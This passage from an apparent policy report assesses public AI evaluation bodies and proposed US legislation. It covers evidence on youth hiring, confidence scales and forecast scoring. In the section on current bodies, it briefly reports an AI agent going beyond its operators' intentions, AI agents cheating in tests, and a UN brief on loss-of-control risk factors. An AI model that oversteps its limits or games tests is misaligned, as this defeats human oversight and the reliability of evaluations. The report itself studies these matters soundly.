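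Part of the decline in exposed occupations reverses an earlier gain. They gained about 13 points relative to the rest during the pandemic and have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the diagnosis blaming AI is flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a correction after the pandemic should have stopped once exposed jobs were back at their old level, and that the gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

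### A test that both sides agree on

Economists could exchange papers like these for years. It is quicker for researchers who disagree to design one study together and write down beforehand what each expects it to find, an approach the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Kahneman had concluded in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. The two reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people. Kahneman's original questions had detected misery well but did little to distinguish among contented people.

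For young workers, the body could pay Brynjolfsson's team and their critics to examine whether firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms that did not. Brynjolfsson's team cannot do this now because ADP removes firms' names from the data. The researchers would ideally have frequent records of all employed people, including their age and occupation. A body with the power to access data could link tax or social insurance records to a survey of firms' AI use, much as the French researchers did on a smaller scale.

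Each side would commit to a prediction. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should drop soon after a firm adopts it, and should drop most where the firm uses AI to replace tasks. If a weak economy is the main cause, hiring should drop by similar amounts at adopters and non-adopters, and recover when the economy does. The two sides would also need to agree on which firms are similar enough to compare, because a struggling firm might adopt AI to save money while cutting staff for other reasons.

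Readers should know who has an interest in the result. Fabien Curto Millet, one of the critics, is Google's chief economist. ADP supplied the Stanford data, supports the Stanford lab financially, and may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information. Including both sides in the collaboration offsets some of the risk of bias. They could still end up disagreeing, but at least about the same numbers.

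### Two scales for confidence

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has the most developed language for reporting uncertainty. Since 2010 it has judged how strong the evidence for each finding is and how far the experts agree, and combined the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where it can also estimate the probability of an outcome, it uses words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90, and "virtually certain" at least 99. Australia's Productivity Commission called its estimate of AI's productivity gain "likely" without saying what probability that meant.

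Fixed words are still easy to misread. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the panel's reports and found that readers took "very likely" to mean something much closer to even odds than the scientists intended. Readers did better when the numbers appeared next to the words, so the body should always print both.

Medicine's GRADE system is more useful for questions of cause. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for five reasons:

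- The studies have a high risk of bias.
- They disagree without a good explanation.
- They concern different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- Their estimates are too imprecise.
- Researchers have probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

Reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if bigger doses produce bigger effects, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect. Reviewers can still disagree about a rating, but each has to give a reason from the list, which others can dispute.

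An AI body could use the climate panel's five levels and GRADE's reasons for raising or lowering a rating. The claim that AI caused part of the American gap would start at low because the studies are observational. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in states where people use Anthropic's chatbot most. This pattern resembles a dose effect and might raise the rating a level. The weaker results in national surveys and in Canada would bring it back down.

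A finding drafted in December 2026 might therefore look like this:

| Claim | Confidence | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since late 2022, hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations in the US and France | High on direction, low on size | Payroll and administrative records agree, but US national survey data show a much smaller employment gap |
| Generative AI caused part of the difference | Low | Automation pattern supports it; education, earlier trends and the Canadian results weaken it |
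| Generative AI has reduced the total number of young people in work | Very low | No study measures what the total would have been without AI |

"Low confidence" in the claim about cause means that the evidence for it is better than the evidence against it, but that one good study could overturn it. The body would have to add an explanation like this to the table, because a company could otherwise quote the word "low" as if the body had cleared AI of blame.

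### Dissent, triggers and a review date

GRADE and the climate panel both aim for an agreed text, which can hide a serious minority view. When J.L. Sheaffer dissented from the Australian commission's 1984 report on technology, his colleagues published his argument and then ignored it. A dissent has more effect if it includes a prediction. Someone who attributes the 19 per cent gap to the economic cycle could predict that it will fall below 10 per cent within two years of a recovery in hiring. Later data can then count against either the dissenter or the majority.

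The majority should make itself equally easy to catch out by naming the evidence that would change its mind. For the table above, it could say that it would lower its confidence in AI as a cause if:

- the gap narrowed for a year while firms' use of AI kept growing;
- complete employment records showed that exposed jobs had moved to small new firms that don't use ADP;
- adopters and similar non-adopters turned out to have cut junior hiring equally.

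It could likewise promise to raise its confidence if the joint test found the steepest falls just after adoption.

The finding should have a review date. One year is reasonable because the main American study of the subject has already gone through several versions, and the review can come sooner if one of the triggers is met. Like a rapid note, the published finding should carry its date.

### Scoring the body's own forecasts

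Averaging a budget watchdog's errors can show whether its forecasts are biased, but a forecast such as "a 70 per cent chance" is never simply right or wrong. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score such forecasts in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 per cent about everything always scores 0.25.

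A single score means little, because events forecast at 70 per cent should fail to happen three times in ten. Suppose the body makes ten such forecasts and seven of the events happen. Its average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50 per cent each time. If it had said 95 per cent each time, its average would have been 0.27, worse than either.

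The rule also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster announces f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster who wants a good score has to announce what they believe.

For young workers, the body might forecast a 70 per cent chance that the American gap, 19 per cent in June 2026, will be wider in June 2027. Anyone could score this forecast against the indicators that Brynjolfsson and colleagues update every month. Claims about what would have happened without AI cannot be scored. The body could also improve its record by choosing easy questions, so outsiders should pick some of them, and the body should publish how a simple rule such as "the trend continues" would have scored.

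A forecast can also score badly because the government acted on it. If the body forecasts a wider gap and the government responds by paying firms to take on trainees, the gap may close. A forecast should therefore state the policies it assumes, and the body should set aside the score if the government changes them.

### How much evidence should come before action

Parliament may have to act while the rating in the table is still "low". The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs on behalf of some 30 governments, calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready and may be impossible to undo.

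In a 2025 *Science* article, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should be based on evidence rather than hype, and should help produce more evidence. They want governments to encourage testing of models before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in the 2025 paper that exposed researchers' undisclosed commercial ties, were responding to an earlier call for evidence-based AI policy by Bommasani and many of the same colleagues. They accept that evidence is indispensable but object to setting a high bar of evidence for regulation. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and companies can choose which evidence to release, so a high bar protects people unevenly. They also point to industries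 that have demanded more proof to buy time, such as tobacco, where an executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product."

Casper and colleagues agree with people closer to Bommasani's view that governments should first make companies reveal more. They disagree about what should happen while the evidence is coming in, and in particular about who has to prove their case. Casper and colleagues think delay usually favours the companies, while people closer to Bommasani's view worry more that a hasty rule will be wrong and hard to repeal.

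Studying a problem and acting on it are separate decisions, as a hypothetical example shows. A training scheme costs $30 million a year. If AI is shutting young people out of office jobs, the scheme saves them $100 million a year in lost earnings. Otherwise it achieves nothing. A $2 million study would settle the question after a year. The table gives the average net benefit over five years.

| Chance that AI is the cause | Run the scheme, no study | Study first, then decide | Run the scheme while studying, then decide |
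| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $50 million | $110 million | $120 million |
| 20% | −$50 million | $54 million | $44 million |

The study is worth its cost in both rows, which supports the point on which Bommasani and Casper agree. The scheme is worth running in the meantime only if the chance is above 30 per cent, the ratio of its cost to its benefit. That threshold is far below the standard of proof a scientific journal would demand, so inconclusive evidence is a poor reason for doing nothing, but the threshold is also too high for a mere possibility to justify the spending.

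The figures make the cautious options look better than they are, because they are based on a study giving a clear answer within a year and young people losing only one year's help by waiting. Someone who misses a first job may earn less for a decade. The figures also depend on ministers being able to stop a failing scheme easily, which is often untrue. An evaluation body should report on each of these conditions, estimate the probability and show the threshold. Parliament then decides which mistake it would rather risk. For a harm as grave as an engineered epidemic, the threshold might be a tiny fraction of one per cent.

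### Sclove's objection

Richard Sclove, an American campaigner for public involvement in science, would object that this procedure still gives experts too much influence. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, a 2010 report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, he argued that OTA had helped create a misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Experts make value judgements when they frame and carry out a study, and a neutral tone conceals those judgements. OTA consulted organised interests, but it had no regular way to hear from ordinary people without a stake in the subject.

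He is right that values enter, and they do so at several points in the study of young workers. Measuring total employment treats a new warehouse job as making up for a lost job at a law firm, which the would-be lawyer may not accept. Stopping at June 2026 leaves out what happens later to people who start their careers late. Choosing a standard of statistical significance also involves a value judgement. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for education, their 9-point estimate was significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the stricter, more usual 5 per cent level. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm, and which error is worse depends on who would be harmed by it.

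But this doesn't make the findings mere opinions. A trade unionist and an AI executive who count ADP's records will both find that young people's employment in exposed occupations at its clients fell by about 11 per cent. The choice between the 18-point and 9-point estimates depends on why graduates are struggling, a factual question that better data could answer. Calling every judgement a value judgement would let anyone dismiss a finding they disliked.

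Readers should be able to see and change the value judgements behind a finding. Each report could open with a short list of these choices, such as the outcome, the comparison, the time limit and the standard of proof, and give the result under at least one alternative. Readers most concerned about people locked out of a profession could then find the hiring figures, while those concerned about overall employment could find the totals.

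Sclove would go further and involve the public directly. He drew on the Danish Board of Technology, which ran consensus conferences from 1987. In each, about 15 people with no special knowledge of the subject spent weekends learning about it, questioned experts in public and wrote their own report. A group that small can't represent a country, and whoever picks the experts and the reading can steer it. Public participation also didn't protect the board from politicians. Denmark ended its state funding around 2012, and it had to continue as a private foundation.

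A panel of this kind would be most useful at the first step of the procedure, before anyone has seen a result. Its members could say which outcomes matter to them and which kind of mistake they would rather the body risked. They might well ask about an outcome that economists would have left out, such as whether junior staff still learn the job when AI does the work they used to learn from.

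## How current and proposed AI bodies measure up

Three public bodies already examine AI for governments: the UK's AI Security Institute, a US center inside the Commerce Department, and a United Nations scientific panel. Members of Congress and a congressional commission have drafted bills to create others. The records of older bodies suggest eight tests for both the existing and the proposed ones: statute, appointments, budget, power to get access from companies, power to start its own studies, duty to publish, duty to respond, and conflict-of-interest rules. A body passes the appointments test only if its leaders have fixed terms and more than one politician chooses them. It passes the budget test only if its money is secure for more than a year.

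A "yes" in the tables below means a law or founding resolution provides the protection. Custom alone counts as a "no" because the government of the day can end it.

| Test | UK AI Security Institute | US center (now CAISSI) | UN scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | No; ministers created it | No; a House bill would provide one | Partly; a General Assembly resolution |
| Appointments | No; government appoints its heads | No; the Commerce Department hires and fires the director | Yes; the Assembly appoints 40 members for three years |
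| Budget | No; about $80 million a year, which ministers can change | No; up to $10 million for 2026 | No fixed sum |
| Access power | No; voluntary agreements | No; voluntary agreements | No; it reviews existing research |
| Own-initiative power | No legal right, though it designs its own tests | No | Partly; it issues briefs on particular topics |
| Duty to publish | No, though it often does | No, and it has reportedly stopped | Yes; an annual report |
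| Duty to respond | No | No | No |
| Conflict rules | General civil service rules | General federal ethics law | Members must disclose interests |

None of the three can compel a company to hand over anything, and no government has to answer any of them.

### The UK AI Security Institute

British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Parliament has passed no law on the institute, so ministers can change its remit again at any time.

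The institute mainly studies models. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, cites tests that the institute published in May. In those tests, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or roughly twelvefold in 18 months. People who defend computer networks need to know that, but a minister can't learn from it how many more British firms criminals have broken into.

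Some of the institute's work comes closer to measuring effects on people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the institute, published an experiment in *Science* in 2025 that measured how far discussing politics with chatbots changed the minds of nearly 77,000 British adults. But the institute has no mandate to track AI's effects on wages or hospital waiting lists. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes employers' software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and prison profiling that falls hardest on Black and ethnic minority people. The committee found that many regulators cover some of these harms but that no single body co-ordinates the regulators.

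There is some evidence that the institute is independent in practice. Narayan lists it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as having reported an incident in which an AI agent went beyond what its operators intended, which is embarrassing for a safety tester to admit. The AI Security Institute (2026) also wrote publicly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. But his office published the letter the next day, so it is weak evidence that the institute could publish something ministers disliked.

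The main weakness of the UK's AI Security Institute is its access to models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British protection against AI, including the lack of any statutory power to see models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute relies on companies' goodwill to see their models, and ministers could use what it finds to regulate them.

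The MPs also say the institute lacks a "power to stop". If ministers gave it that power, it would become a regulator, and companies would have more reason to hide problems from its testers. It would be better to give the institute the right to see models and leave the power to block them with someone else.

The government has no duty to respond to the institute's findings, but ministers would have to address a finding if a parliamentary committee adopted it as its own recommendation. For example, the government has two months to respond to the human rights committee's report.

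A dispute at another British body suggests that general conflict rules leave too much to discretion. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Anthropic appointed him to what Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called a global lobbying role, and he intended to stay on at ARIA. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for the person to manage by stepping out of the room. An evaluation body's statute should specify in advance which conflicts, if any, are that serious.

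### The US center

The American center has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from an executive order requiring the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes.

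The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is meant to be industry's main contact in the US government and to test models under voluntary agreements. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it has a side in arguments about AI rules. Its remit does not include studying AI's effects on jobs, schools or health.

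The same page features a blog post about AI agents that cheat in tests and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. There may be few further publications. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, says that the center has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

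It also has no permanent head. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST is now also the acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

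Critics fear officials will soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to President Trump could bring the center more attention and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But an office whose budget depends on a president's favor will find it hard to publish anything that embarrasses him.

In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment until the right figure was clearer. Obernolte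 is also leading a broader draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override many state AI laws and provide for monitoring AI's effects on the workforce. The monitoring provision is the closest these bills come to a duty to study impacts.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's job is to review existing research and publish an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it.

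The UN scientific panel has the widest remit of the three. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven fields, including the economy, human rights, child safety, health and education, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel studies impacts only through other people's research. It has no surveys or company records of its own, and it cannot review studies that companies choose not to publish.

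The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the panel published a brief on it on 21 September. Researchers had long warned that loss of control needs an AI system with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that all three came together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. Other evaluators could copy that wording. The panel released the brief in an "advance unedited version" to reach world leaders while they were in New York. Similar haste hurt OTA in 1984, though nobody seems to have found a serious error in the brief.

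The panel's broad membership makes it more legitimate but may make its reports less clear. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels must be free of political influence but alert to political realities, and that they decline when they lose this balance. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the preliminary report has already lost it. He objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train the systems, even though the report itself attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. When forty experts must agree on a definition, they will tend to drop anything that one of them dislikes. The choice of definition is a value judgement, and a report should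 list such judgements on its first page.

### The American proposals

On 29 October 2026 four Democrats and Obernolte introduced H.R. 10946, which would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Two other drafts come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to study biotechnology and security. A different kind of proposal would have a government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies' safety claims.

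Published accounts of H.R. 10946 do not cover every test. Cells marked "2023" describe its predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), or the parts of the 1972 Act that the predecessor kept. The sponsors may have changed those provisions.

| Test | H.R. 10946 | Tech FUTURES draft | Tech CONNECT draft | Verification organisations |
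| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Yes | Yes, but Congress must renew it after 10 years | Yes | Only for the licensing scheme |
| Appointments | Partly; an evenly split board picks a director it can dismiss (2023) | Partly; the head of GAO picks the director | No; either chamber can remove the head | No; private owners decide |
| Budget | No sum named | $13.4 million a year authorised | No sum named | Usually fees from companies |
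| Access power | Partly; companies only if the board issues a subpoena (2023) | Partly; GAO's right to government records | Partly; federal agencies must supply information | By contract |
| Own-initiative power | Yes, after consulting the board (2023) | Yes, under GAO's rules | No | No; a client hires them |
| Duty to publish | Yes, with exceptions (2023) | No | No | Not settled |
| Duty to respond | No (2023) | Partly; agencies must answer GAO's recommendations | No | No |
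| Conflict rules | Optional (2023) | Partly; staff may not use property or rights that compromise independence | Partly; disclosure and lobbying limits | Not settled |

The 2023 bill fixed some of OTA's best-known faults. Any member of Congress could ask for a study. The office would aim to accept equal numbers of requests from each party and would have to explain its decisions to requesters. The leaders of both parties would jointly choose the board. But the rule on equal numbers applies to requests from "members" of a party, so it isn't clear how the office would count a request from a committee, which the majority controls.

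The duty to publish also has a gap. The 2023 bill added a requirement to release the findings of completed analyses, but put it in a sentence of the 1972 Act that lets the board withhold material exempt under freedom of information law. One exemption covers companies' confidential commercial information, which will include much of the evidence about AI.

Funding is the larger doubt. H.R. 10946 does not specify an amount, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked appropriators for $6 million, roughly half of OTA's first-year budget after inflation. A committee had approved an earlier request by voice vote, but the final spending law left it out. The bill also has very little time, because this Congress ends in early January 2027 and the sponsors would then have to start again.

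### Answers in two weeks

H.R. 10946 would require the office to answer questions within two weeks. This responds to the fair complaint that OTA was slow, and members who get useful answers may defend the office when someone proposes to close it. But the number of questions could overwhelm a small staff. If each of the 541 members and delegates asked three questions a year and each answer took four working days, the answers would take 6,492 working days a year, or about 30 analysts working full time. At $200,000 each for pay and overheads, those analysts would cost about $6 million, leaving no money for long studies.

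Two weeks is also too short to find two outside reviewers and respond to their comments. The 2023 version let staff brief members without the board's review, provided they relied on existing research and their own expertise. Keeping politicians from reviewing these briefings is sensible, but someone else should check them. The two-week deadline could apply only to questions that published evidence can answer, with a longer one, such as six weeks, for anything contentious. The office would also need to be allowed to answer "nobody knows yet" by the deadline.

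### Experts on leave from industry

The new bill would also let the office use scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. The office could then afford people who have worked on current models. They would leave before the office had finished responding to criticism of a year-long study, so permanent staff would still have to lead the work.

The conflict of interest is more serious, because someone on leave has a job to go back to and may own shares in the employer. An engineer with $2 million of unvested stock could lose far more from a fall in the share price than the office could pay in a year. The main federal criminal law on financial conflicts covers the executive branch, not Congress's staff. The 2023 version left the matter to "such policies as the Board chooses to prescribe", so the board could have prescribed none.

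The bill should ban payments from the employer during the leave and keep these experts off studies of the employer and its direct competitors. The rule should cover competitors because an engineer may be as keen to find fault with a rival as to protect a colleague. Some good people would refuse the job on these terms, particularly if they had to give up shares. The office would then depend more on academics, who may have less direct knowledge of the newest systems.

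### Whether Congress needs a new office

Some people who want better technical advice for Congress think a new office is the wrong way to get it. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the question at Congress's request. Takano (2024) told appropriators that the review found gaps in the help provided by the Congressional Research Service and GAO, including a lack of shorter reports and early warning of new technologies. It recommended strengthening both agencies and adding a small advisory office. Takano, who wants to revive OTA, pointed out that Congress had strengthened the agencies but had not added the office.

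The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's two drafts follow much the same plan. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's existing technology office into law. It would guarantee staff "complete research independence", give the office its own line in GAO's budget request and let any member of Congress ask for help. According to the commission's summary, the bill "would appropriate" $13.4 million a year, but the text only authorises that sum, so appropriators could provide less. The office's first listed duty is to analyse assessments and recommendations that the president or an agency sends to Congress, an odd priority when private companies are developing the technology.

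The Federation of American Scientists supports H.R. 10946 and has long kept OTA's archive. In *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, it replies that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, while the Research Service has to cover every subject before Congress. That is true of both agencies as a whole, but less so of GAO's technology office, which exists to do this work. If Congress will spend only $6 million, it would probably get more AI research by giving that office a statutory basis and the $13.4 million. A separate office is the better choice if Congress will pay for one at least as large as OTA and let it see company records.

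A second objection is that a new body would slow innovation. Obernolte, a sponsor of H.R. 10946, says he wants laws that solve problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation". An evaluation body cannot delay a product, but its requests for data take up companies' time. Its findings may lead to strict laws, but they may equally lead to fewer laws. Australia's Productivity Commission, for example, advised against mandatory AI guardrails.

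Others fear that large firms would use such a body to their own advantage. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support, according to ABC News. It may simply want competent testers in government, but a large company can also benefit from official tests that smaller rivals find expensive to prepare for.

This worry applies most strongly to independent verification organisations. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, originally offered developers that passed such a check a defence against some lawsuits. A company would be buying legal protection along with the evaluation, so it would have reason to prefer a lenient checker. Pooled funding would reduce that danger. Even with strict verifiers, a public body would still have to find out what happened to the people using the systems.

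### Three provisions of the Tech CONNECT draft, rewritten

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The office would direct questions from members of Congress to the right agency and do extra research when no agency could help. In a July fact sheet, the commission was still inviting members to sponsor the bill, so this is a good time to change the text. One error is easy to fix. The clause that sets a 90-day deadline for the first appointment cites the wrong paragraph, so read literally, it tells congressional leaders to remove the Advisor by that deadline.

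The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally belong to the majority party in their chambers, would appoint the Advisor from six candidates. The term is five years and renewable, and either chamber could remove the Advisor by a simple resolution, without giving a reason. A better provision would be:

> The majority and minority leaders of both chambers shall jointly appoint the Advisor for a single term of five years. If they do not agree within 60 days, the Comptroller General shall choose from the six candidates. Congress may remove the Advisor only for misconduct or incapacity, by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, after giving written reasons and 30 days to reply.

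An Advisor who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the leaders, and one angry chamber could no longer dismiss an Advisor over a single report. But Congress might be stuck for years with a mediocre Advisor.

The second weak provision concerns industry. The office would hold monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries", and could take unpaid staff without asking who else was paying them. The replacement could read:

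> Speakers at briefings shall disclose their employers and financial interests. If a speaker has a financial interest in the subject, the Office shall also invite a speaker who has none. The Office shall publish the speakers' names, interests and slides within seven days. It shall not accept unpaid work from anyone whose employer has a financial interest in that work.

Members would still hear from the people who build the systems, but they would also hear their claims challenged in the same room. Some executives would speak less frankly or stay away. The office would also have to pay for expertise that companies now offer free. Four specialists at $250,000 each would cost $1 million a year.

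The draft also lets the office produce an assessment only when a committee or member asks, and does not require it to publish the result. A member could ask about AI in hiring, dislike the answer and put it in a drawer. To prevent that, the provision should become:

> The Office shall prepare assessments at the request of any committee or Member, and may choose the subjects of up to a quarter of its assessments itself. It shall publish each assessment within 30 days of finishing it, removing only classified material and trade secrets.

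Publishing the assessments would let other members, journalists and the companies concerned check the work. It would also make members more careful about what they ask, since their questions can reveal their plans. Informal briefings and advice on draft bills should therefore stay private. Each published assessment would also cost more, because staff would need outside reviewers before putting the office's name on it. The draft authorises no money. Its sponsors could add a sum, but appropriators would still decide every year whether to provide it.
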